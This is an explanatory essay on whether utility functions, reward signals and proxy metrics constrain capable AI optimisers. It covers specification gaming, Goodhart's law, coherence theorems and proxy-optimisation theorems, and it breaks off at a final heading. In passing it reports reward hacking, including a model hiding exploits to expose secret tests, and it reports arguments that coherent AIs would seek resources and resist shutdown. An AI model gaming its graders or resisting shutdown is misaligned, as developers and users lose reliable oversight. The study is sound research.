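# Do formal objectives constrain capable optimisers? Utility functions, proxy scores and alignment metrics

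## What would it mean for a formal objective to constrain a system?

A formal objective is a goal stated precisely enough for a person or a program to compute a score from it. Decision theorists use utility functions, which assign higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Engineers train AI systems on reward signals, then compare the finished systems using benchmark scores and alignment tests, which developers run to check whether a model behaves as they intend. Each of these stands in for a true objective, which is what the designer or the user wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. People have long disagreed about how far a formal objective constrains a capable system to pursue the true one, and much of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by "constrain".

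### A boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

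The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every target is worth p points, that a normal run passes N of them once each, and that the three in the lagoon reappear every τ seconds. The normal run earns at most Np. Circling for t seconds earns about 3pt/τ, which exceeds Np once t is greater than Nτ/3. Because the score from circling keeps growing with time, it overtakes the score from finishing in any long enough game.

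Targets earn points because a boat that hits them is usually on its way round the course. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes the general pattern, in which reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best, but "potential-based" shaping avoids this by making the bonus for a move equal to the change in some fixed measure of position. A loop back to the starting point then earns nothing overall, leaving aside any discount on later rewards. Reappearing targets lack this property, whereas points for distance along the course, with the same points deducted for going backwards, would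 have had it.

The boat race illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The game score is the formal objective and finishing the race is the true objective. The score is also a proxy, because OpenAI used it in place of the true objective. The points that the learning algorithm receives are the reward, and whatever assigns them is the grader, which here is the game's own code but in other cases is a person or another model. An optimiser is a system or process that searches for options that score highly on some objective. The training process was certainly an optimiser, but it is harder to say whether the trained boat was one too. An optimiser doesn't have to learn from rewards; it can also be an evolutionary search. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) discusses the boat alongside a circuit that was produced by such a search and worked by picking up radio signals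 from nearby computers.

The boat's behaviour is specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, because it scored highly on the proxy in a way that defeated the proxy's purpose. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the experimenter wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high scores should be pleased with what the boat did in the lagoon. They place it on a spectrum with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and helped it beat Lee Sedol. Both show the same sort of inventiveness, but in Go the specification was right.

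### How a reward changes behaviour

The boat is trained by reinforcement learning. The agent has a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At first the boat steers more or less at random, but occasionally it hits a target and the grader issues points. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) calls the next step credit assignment. The algorithm works out which earlier decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, the change to the parameters after action a in situation s is proportional to R · ∇ log π(a | s). The second factor is the direction of change that makes the action more probable, and the reward R sets how far to move. Over many games, actions that first scored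 by accident become habits. R appears in this formula only as a multiplier on the update, and the boat can learn the habit without representing points at all.

Developers of language models run the same loop with other graders. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to score answers in a way that predicts those preferences, and training adjusts the language model to raise its score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the target as the average reward-model score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the second term penalises the model for drifting from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can also replace the human judges with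 an AI model, or with a program that runs unit tests or checks a final answer. With any of these graders, the update reinforces behaviour that scores well, whether good or bad. If a model cheats in training and the grader gives it full marks, its tendency to cheat grows stronger, which Rogero (2026) calls almost tautological in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.

### Four claims that sound alike

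"The score constrains the boat" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

An observer who watches the lagoon might say that the boat acts as if it valued points above finishing. The observer is using the objective as a description, a utility function that fits the boat's choices. Saying that this function constrains the boat then means that the boat's future choices will also fit it. That claim can be tested only if the observer fixes the function beforehand, because a function written afterwards to suit whatever the boat did rules nothing out. For example, "it wants points" and "it likes this lagoon" fit the existing footage equally well, but moving the targets could show which one predicts the boat's behaviour better.

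Other systems contain the objective and search on it. A simple chess program scores the positions it can reach and plays the move that leads to the best one. Value iteration, a textbook method, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states until the estimates settle. The agent then acts to reach the highest values. In these systems, the objective is the quantity that the system maximises. This is a strong claim, because it implies that the system will take a higher-scoring option whenever its search can find one, whatever else that option brings about. An observer could refute the claim by showing that the system found such an option and passed it over. The objective therefore constrains the system's choices very tightly, but it doesn't protect anything it leaves out.

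The boat's score, by contrast, was a training signal. Once OpenAI stops training, the parameters stay fixed and the boat keeps circling without anyone issuing more points. *Two notions of a goal* separates the metric that shapes an agent while it learns from the state that the agent then tries to bring about, and notes that only the pursuit continues after training ends. So to say that a training signal constrained a system is to say that training strengthened what scored well in the situations that came up. This leaves open what the system will do in new situations. The updates that strengthened "hit targets" may have strengthened "turn in this bay" just as much, since the two always came together in the lagoon. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a further complication called mesa-optimisation, where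 a trained model is itself an optimiser and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

OpenAI also used the CoastRunners score as a test. A test leaves the system unchanged but informs the people who decide whether to release, retrain or discard it. It therefore constrains the system only through their decisions, and only as well as they can predict the system's behaviour from the score. On a benchmark for racing games, the boat outscored human players without finishing a race. In practice, testing can also become a form of training. A developer who builds twenty versions and keeps whichever tests best is optimising against the test, even if no version received a reward from it.

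### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the gap between a measure and its purpose, comes from British monetary policy. Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?* that the Bank of England, which he joined in 1968, asked for a study of whether the public's demand for money was predictable. The results, which the Bank published in 1970, suggested that the amount of money people held bore a stable relation to incomes and interest rates, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank had kept direct limits on bank lending more or less continuously since 1939 and wanted to drop them. The study supported this change, because if demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, interest rates alone could replace the limits.

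The limits ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money grew far faster than the equation predicted, even though interest rates had reached 13 percent by the autumn of 1973. The relation for broad money had broken down within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the trouble to the reform itself, which made banks compete so fiercely for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

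Meanwhile the relation for M1 held. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries at the time, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this observation into a joking footnote in a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, writing that once the authorities use a statistical pattern to control something, the pattern "will tend to collapse". The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

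Both wordings predict a failure without explaining how it happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects for the proxy selects for noise as well. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone gets the tallest players and misses some of the best.
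- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges may read low once the wind exceeds what their makers designed them for, so their top readings stop tracking the damage.
- Causal: somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who alters the marks has taught the pupils nothing.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

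*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law, and the objection has force. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus noise, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. An option that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then expected to be 2 points better than average on the goal. The proxy overstates how good the top options are, but the highest-scoring one is still the best bet, and anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct the estimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) accordingly treats this variant as the easiest to deal with, and extremal failure as harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant keep the regressional variant on the list because it is the one that nobody can avoid, since every inexact measure has it.

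The causal and adversarial variants carry over to language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a hypothetical reward model that has learned to credit long answers because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Training against it would make answers longer without making them better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect adversarial effects in their own experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. But the cases Rogero collects from 2026 include a model that hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests.

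The boat looks like an extremal case, because the score rises with progress round the course in ordinary play but stops doing so at very high scores. It could also be a case like the cobra bounty, with OpenAI in the role of the government and the boat in that of the breeder. That depends on whether the boat was pursuing points, as the breeders pursued money, or had only acquired a habit that points once strengthened, and the footage from the lagoon isn't enough to tell which.

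### Positions on whether objectives bind

Some hold that a formal objective binds a system to exactly what it specifies. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, compares it to King Midas's wish: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Turner holds that reward shapes a system but does not generally become what the system pursues. On a third view, the proxy works while optimisation is limited. Wang and colleagues say that high reward correlates with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation later pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the grader has hardly seen and scores inaccurately. A fourth view is that an objective binds fully where checking is exact, because a grader that can verify exactly what people want leaves no gap to exploit.

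Russell and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Russell assumes a system that is already optimising a function. If the function depends on only some of the variables, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. For example, the boat's score depended on targets and not on the state of the boat, so catching fire did not lower the score. Turner asks whether training on a reward produces a system that optimises that reward. Both can be right, since a true maximiser would behave as Russell says, and training may not produce one. They conflict only over systems that developers have trained on a score but not explicitly built to maximise it, including today's language models.

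Wang and colleagues argue that even programmatic checkers are vulnerable to reward hacking, contrary to a common assumption, because they are narrow. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working. This matters only if the user wanted sound reasoning, in which case the answer was a proxy for it, however exactly the program checked it.

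## Does having a utility function limit what a system will do?

An observer can describe the CoastRunners boat as valuing points above finishing the race without knowing how its neural network works. Decision theorists have specified precisely when such a description is possible, and some writers on AI have used their account to predict how very capable systems will behave. Those predictions are useful only if the description rules out some behaviour.

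### From choices to numbers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard account in 1944. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the four axioms that the agent's preferences must satisfy. In plain words:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
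- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function U represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

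Suppose an agent prefers a carrot to a banana and a banana to an apple. If we set the apple's utility at 0 and the carrot's at 1, we can find the banana's by offering the agent a choice between a certain banana and a gamble that pays a carrot with probability p and an apple otherwise. We raise p until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, the banana's utility is 0.7. Only the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Multiplying all three utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 12 and 15, which rank every gamble as before. The agent is still indifferent between the banana and the gamble, for example, because 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. The agent's choices therefore fix its utilities only up to a scale and a zero point, so a utility of 12 does not by itself show whether the agent is doing well.

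In this small world, the function does limit the agent. Anyone who knows the three numbers can predict its choice between any two gambles over the three items, including gambles it has never been offered. For instance, it should keep the banana rather than take a 60 percent chance of the carrot. But the limit comes from the axioms, which make the agent's choices consistent, and the function summarises those choices. The agent need not contain the function or calculate with it.

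### Paying to go in circles

The usual reason to expect an AI to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose money for nothing. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, imagines an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny each time to swap the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. If it begins with £1, then after 99 swaps it has an apple and 1p. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function over these items fits the agent's choices, because the banana would have to score above the apple, the carrot above the banana, and the apple above the carrot.

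*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an explainer on the online reference site Arbital, makes a similar case about trade-offs. Its example is a hospital manager who cares only about the number of lives saved. If the manager pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, moving the money would save more lives. A manager who has no such improvement left to make behaves approximately as if every life had the same price, even if the manager finds the idea of a price repugnant and never thinks of a figure. The fruit trader and the wasteful manager both follow what decision theorists call a dominated strategy, meaning they could have done something better in some respect they cared about and worse in none.

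Bales attributes to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky the argument that capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. On this argument, agents whose preferences break the axioms are open to sure losses, and developers and competition will remove such losses from capable systems. Arbital adds that a machine much cleverer than people would look coherent to them even if it were imperfect, because they could not spot its mistakes. Thornley notes that people who accept the argument typically also expect such systems to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

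### A utility function for twitching

Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the system's next action. Let U(h, a) equal 1 if a is what the system would do after h, and 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 steps, the system's actual behaviour scores 1,000, and any departure from it scores less.

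One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Its utility function assigns 1 to twitching at every step while the motors work, and 1 to lying still at every step after they fail, so the robot gets a perfect score. If it had stopped twitching at step 501 and rolled over to a charger, a function that assigned 1 to that action at that step would have fitted its behaviour just as well. Knowing that the robot "maximises a utility function" therefore does not help an observer predict what it will do at step 501.

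The function that describes Shah's robot is easily confused with one that counts twitches. A system that searched for ways to maximise its lifetime total of twitches would skip one twitch to recharge if that let it make a thousand more, and it might well resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Shah's robot does neither, but both functions fit its observed behaviour equally well until the battery runs low. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound and makes much the same distinction between maximising some function and being an optimisation process.

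The same construction makes the fruit trader's choices consistent with the axioms. Bales points out that the trader may value a banana at the first swap above an apple at the first swap, a carrot at the second above a banana at the second, and an apple at the third above a carrot at the third. The trader is then maximising its utility, and the sequence of fruit it prefers is an expensive one.

The money pump therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are holdings of fruit and pennies, the trader fits no utility function and is plainly wasting money. But every agent fits some utility function over whole histories, so the axioms exclude nobody if those are the outcomes. Shah grants that the theorem is more restrictive when outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, but sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function will be defined over such states. People's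 preferences also depend on how a state came about, since most people care whether someone earned a sum of money or stole it.

Grace (2021) gives the best answer in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which is that coherence can matter by making some behaviours more likely than others, even if it rules none out. Training is an obvious way for this to happen. Developers mostly grade systems on results, and a system that wastes resources on circular trades gets worse results, so training tends to remove that behaviour. It is logically possible for a system to value circular trades for their own sake, but that preference would be unlikely to survive training.

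Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot on purpose, but says this is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the theorem. That seems right, so anyone who predicts that an AI will seek resources has to argue from how people train and select AI systems, and once they have done so the theorem adds rather little.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley disputes an earlier step, the claim that agents who break the axioms face sure losses, and focuses on the completeness axiom. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, but adding a dollar to one pot will make them choose it. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when offered an extra dollar with the egg. Thornley calls this second condition a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function over eggs, albums and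 dollars represents its preferences.

A trader may be able to pump this agent. Suppose it starts with the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers it the album in exchange. It may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. If the trader then offers it the egg alone for the album, it may accept again, leaving it a dollar worse off even though it knew which trades were coming. But unlike the fruit trader, whose preferences pushed it into every swap, this agent has no preference that pushes it into either trade. It can also protect itself by never accepting anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. Under that rule, once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone.

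Thornley proves that following this rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from the last trade to the first. This also weakens the case for the other three axioms, because Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the fullest treatment of the subject, assumes completeness when it argues for them.

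Arbital's explainer is partly defensible. It describes a large family of results that each link one way of avoiding self-inflicted loss to one kind of consistency, and such results do exist. Thornley examines the usual candidates. The "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent can avoid some kinds of guaranteed loss only if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley looks right to reject the claim that matters for AI, that avoiding sure losses is enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximiser.

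Bales wants a model of how an AI will behave, whatever goes on inside it, and suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for this purpose. He is partly right, because an agent that swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, then refuses the egg alone, has done exactly what an agent that ranks the album first would do. But the next day, facing a fresh choice between the egg alone and the album, the same agent may take the egg. No utility function over eggs, albums and dollars fits its choices on both days. A utility function over histories does, but a function of that kind also fits the twitching robot.

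Thornley's proof also has a weakness, since it assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming, and real systems seldom do. An agent taken by surprise may be left only with options worse than something it turned down earlier, and the rule then gives it no way to choose. Thornley responds that any loss in such a case is due to the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. That is a fair defence of the preferences, but a developer whose system keeps losing money may still train away the gaps in its preferences.

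### Would a capable system bother?

Even if breaking the axioms leaves an agent open to exploitation, Bales doubts that a capable AI would be free of the problem. He begins with continuity, for which nobody has produced a true money pump. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1 percent risk, a 0.01 percent risk, or any smaller one. That may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. An AI that treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would behave this way, and it's hard to see how anyone could profit from it.

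He then looks at organisations that have survived plenty of competition. Many company boards decide by majority vote. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Companies keep voting anyway, presumably because these cycles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

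An exploitable preference costs nothing until somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Nor do the axioms protect an agent from fraud, threats or a rival who understands the stock market better. Against these modest benefits Bales sets several costs:

- Effort spent on removing inconsistencies is effort not spent on, say, learning about the stock market.
- Calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable.
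- An AI with circular preferences might have reason not to straighten them out in a successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor might pay to swap C for A, which the AI itself regards as a change for the worse.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits. He accepts the reply that a system doesn't need full immunity, since it could be coherent in the situations it meets most often, or in those where people are likely to exploit it, and incoherent elsewhere. He thinks the pressure to avoid exploitation will move AI systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise have been, though not necessarily very close. This weaker argument withstands the objections, but it yields few predictions without a further claim about which utility functions an AI is likely to have (simple ones, perhaps).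 Making that claim requires knowledge of AI systems, which the axioms don't supply.

Even if the pressure worked perfectly, the result might still be dreadful. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper mainly about when maximising a proxy does harm, Neth argues that an AI could obey every axiom and kill everyone. He is replying to the suggestion that people should stop trying to write utility functions and simply require an AI to obey the axioms. The axioms restrict the pattern of an AI's preferences but not their content, so a system that maximises a badly chosen proxy obeys them as fully as one that maximises human welfare. Requiring the AI to learn what people prefer as well doesn't solve the problem, because the representation theorems show that, under suitable assumptions, learning someone's preferences is the same task as learning their utility function.

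### Utility functions fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether utility functions fixed in advance could predict new choices by 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, ranging from being given a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt gave a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure to pick the most informative ones.

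They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. The randomness allows for some inconsistent choices, and the quality of the fit measures how orderly the choices are otherwise.

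Utility functions fit the models' choices steadily better as the models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for circular preferences like the fruit trader's. In the largest models, the probability of a circle was below 1 percent. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. These results are not trivial in Shah's sense, because the outcomes were ordinary descriptions fixed beforehand, and a function with one entry per history would not have helped predict new answers.

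The fitted functions predicted answers in other formats less accurately. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time. That is far better than chance, but the functions still mispredicted many choices.

In one of several alarming results, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to imply a trade-off of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers estimated this rate by fitting curves to the model's choices about different numbers of people in different countries. They note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly, and they take this as a sign that large-scale analysis uncovers values that direct questions miss. The discrepancy could equally mean that the model's answers depend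 on how the question is asked.

The forced choice also hides some of what the theorists were arguing about, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" will do so whether it is indifferent or has one of Thornley's gaps. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. Telling indifference from a gap would require something like the extra dollar, a small improvement to one option to see whether an even split shifts towards it. Averaging over both orders adds another ambiguity, because a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the options.

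Changing the order of the options is a mild test. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated preferences with their choices in concrete cases, and its materials include a reworded description of a treatment programme that saves 100 people, to check for framing effects. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) puts the question used in *Utility Engineering* to models in two formats, one that requires only a letter as the answer and one that lets the model reason first. It also asks models to choose between a fixed alternative and graded versions of a statement. If each grade is better than the one before, a model with a stable utility function should change its choice at most once as the grades rise.

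In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) sampled preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products from nine models with downloadable weights. Each model's favourite outcomes stabilised quickly under repeated sampling, and the patterns persisted when the researchers changed the prompts, the order of the options and the randomness of the output. However, the models agreed very little with one another, even about their top choices, and the choice of model affected the results more than the wording did. This is in tension with *Utility Engineering*, which reports that utilities converge as models grow, though tastes in restaurants may simply vary more between models than views about states of the world.

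*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the *Utility Engineering* procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. When models were asked to choose between two outcomes, the fitted functions predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back for testing, and no model fell below 88.9 percent on any topic. Model size made little difference: the small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6 percent and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4. In behavioural experiments, however, the preferences failed to act as incentives, and the fitted rankings were a poor guide to which outcomes a model would work for.

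## When does maximising a proxy damage what it stands for?

A chess program maximises only the score it computes, and a more capable system might likewise maximise only a proxy for what people want. Russell compared giving such a system an objective to King Midas's wish, and warned that the system would often push variables missing from the objective to extremes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this warning mathematically and asked when those extremes leave people worse off.

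### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. True utility rises with each feature if the others stay the same. The resources a state requires also rise with every feature, and only states that require no more than is available are feasible. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. A machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

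If this process converges, every feature that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy, and using those resources on a feature that the proxy includes would raise the proxy. The proxy would therefore not yet be at its maximum, and the process would not have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The best ranking gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers maximise revenue plus engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1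 each while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, which reaches the limit and gives a total of 16. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and, if no feature can go below zero, lowers the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the ranking shifts evenly, true utility rises to 20 before it falls to 14.1.

The argument assumes that cost rises with every feature. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, complained that assumptions of this kind "are doing a lot of work". They imply that everything people value competes for the same resources, which isn't always so. A farmer who maximises harvests over many years will look after the soil, even if soil quality isn't part of the score, because poor soil gives poor harvests. The model excludes this case because it assumes that better soil always leaves less for the harvest. Its conclusion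 is most reliable for features that do compete with the proxy for resources.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth uses a smaller example, with happiness x and beauty y as the only features. True utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither feature is negative. Each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before, so an even split is best. Then 2^x and 2^y are both 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64.

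Suppose nobody can measure beauty, y, so a system maximises happiness, x, alone. It does best by letting y fall to 0. Since 2^0 = 1, that leaves 19 for happiness, so x reaches about 4.25 and the final state is worth about 4.25 in total. The system has done harm if the world began at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but a little good if it began at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

The model doesn't specify the path the system takes, but suppose the system uses up spare resources before it reduces beauty. From (3, 3), it can raise happiness (x) to 3.58 while beauty (y) stays at 3, and true utility rises with the proxy. After that, any further increase in happiness requires a reduction in beauty.

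| Beauty (y) | Most happiness available (x) | True utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Cutting beauty from 3 to 2 raises happiness by only 0.42, and cutting it from 1 to 0 raises happiness by only 0.08. Both changes lose far more than they gain, but the proxy measures only the gains. A system that starts from (2, 2) can raise x to 4 without reducing beauty, so true utility first climbs to 6. It then falls to 4.25, still above where it started, as the system gives up beauty to raise x further.

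### When the damage has no limit

Beauty can't fall below zero in this example. If it could fall to −10, the system would push it there, because that would raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. True utility would then be about −5.68, and a lower floor would reduce it further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify when damage can grow without limit like this. Consider all the states that are within the budget and have at least a chosen level of utility, ignoring the floors. Their condition is that this set is compact for every level, however low. For sets of this kind, that means the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or lower utility below the chosen level. The condition is plausible where returns diminish, so that each further unit of a feature does less good or uses more resources. Zhuang and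 Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous, meaning that for any level of utility, maximising the proxy ends at or below that level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

Neth gives a case in which compactness fails and the proxy is harmless. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of resources adds more true utility when spent on y than on x, so maximising y also maximises true utility, however far x falls. For example, when x is −10, y can reach 15 and true utility is 20.

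The NeurIPS reviewer paraphrased the theorem in everyday words as saying that moving arbitrarily far can do arbitrary harm unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing arbitrary harm, which is close to a tautology. The reviewer still thought it worthwhile to turn such intuitions into theorems.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the happiness example even though a system that starts from (2, 2) increases utility. The theorem shows only that the damage would be large if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. Compactness is too strong because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every state as before, so moving from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) is still a loss. But every feasible state now scores above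 0, even one in which beauty is at minus a million, so the set of feasible states with utility of at least 0 is unbounded and compactness fails.

Both complaints are correct, but they matter less for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's question, which was when a proxy can make things arbitrarily bad. If utility has a lower limit, no proxy can. Whether a proxy does any harm at all is a different question and needs a different condition.

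### Worse than the best, or worse than before

Neth proposes two conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so when Minimal Balance holds, the system always ends up short of the best state. The condition holds in the happiness example wherever the system starts, because beauty in the best state is 3.32, which is above its minimum.

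A system can fall short of the best possible world and still improve on the starting point, as it does when it takes the world from (2, 2) to (4.25, 0). Actual Balance therefore compares the outcome with the starting point. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. This guarantees that maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it was at the start. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, and it fails at (2, 2).

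Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If every state with an omitted feature at its minimum is worse than the present one, little is left to prove once we know that an omitted feature will end at its minimum. But people can often judge whether Actual Balance holds without writing down a utility function. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications. Its members need only ask whether any number of papers of the lowest possible significance would amount to better research than they do now. They can answer this with a ranking of states, whereas compactness depends on utilities that are fixed up to a choice of scale and zero point, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

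Neth also defines two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy, which is about 2.40 in the example. This is the most utility anyone should give up to learn the true utility function and maximise that instead. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state, which is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

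### When the damage starts

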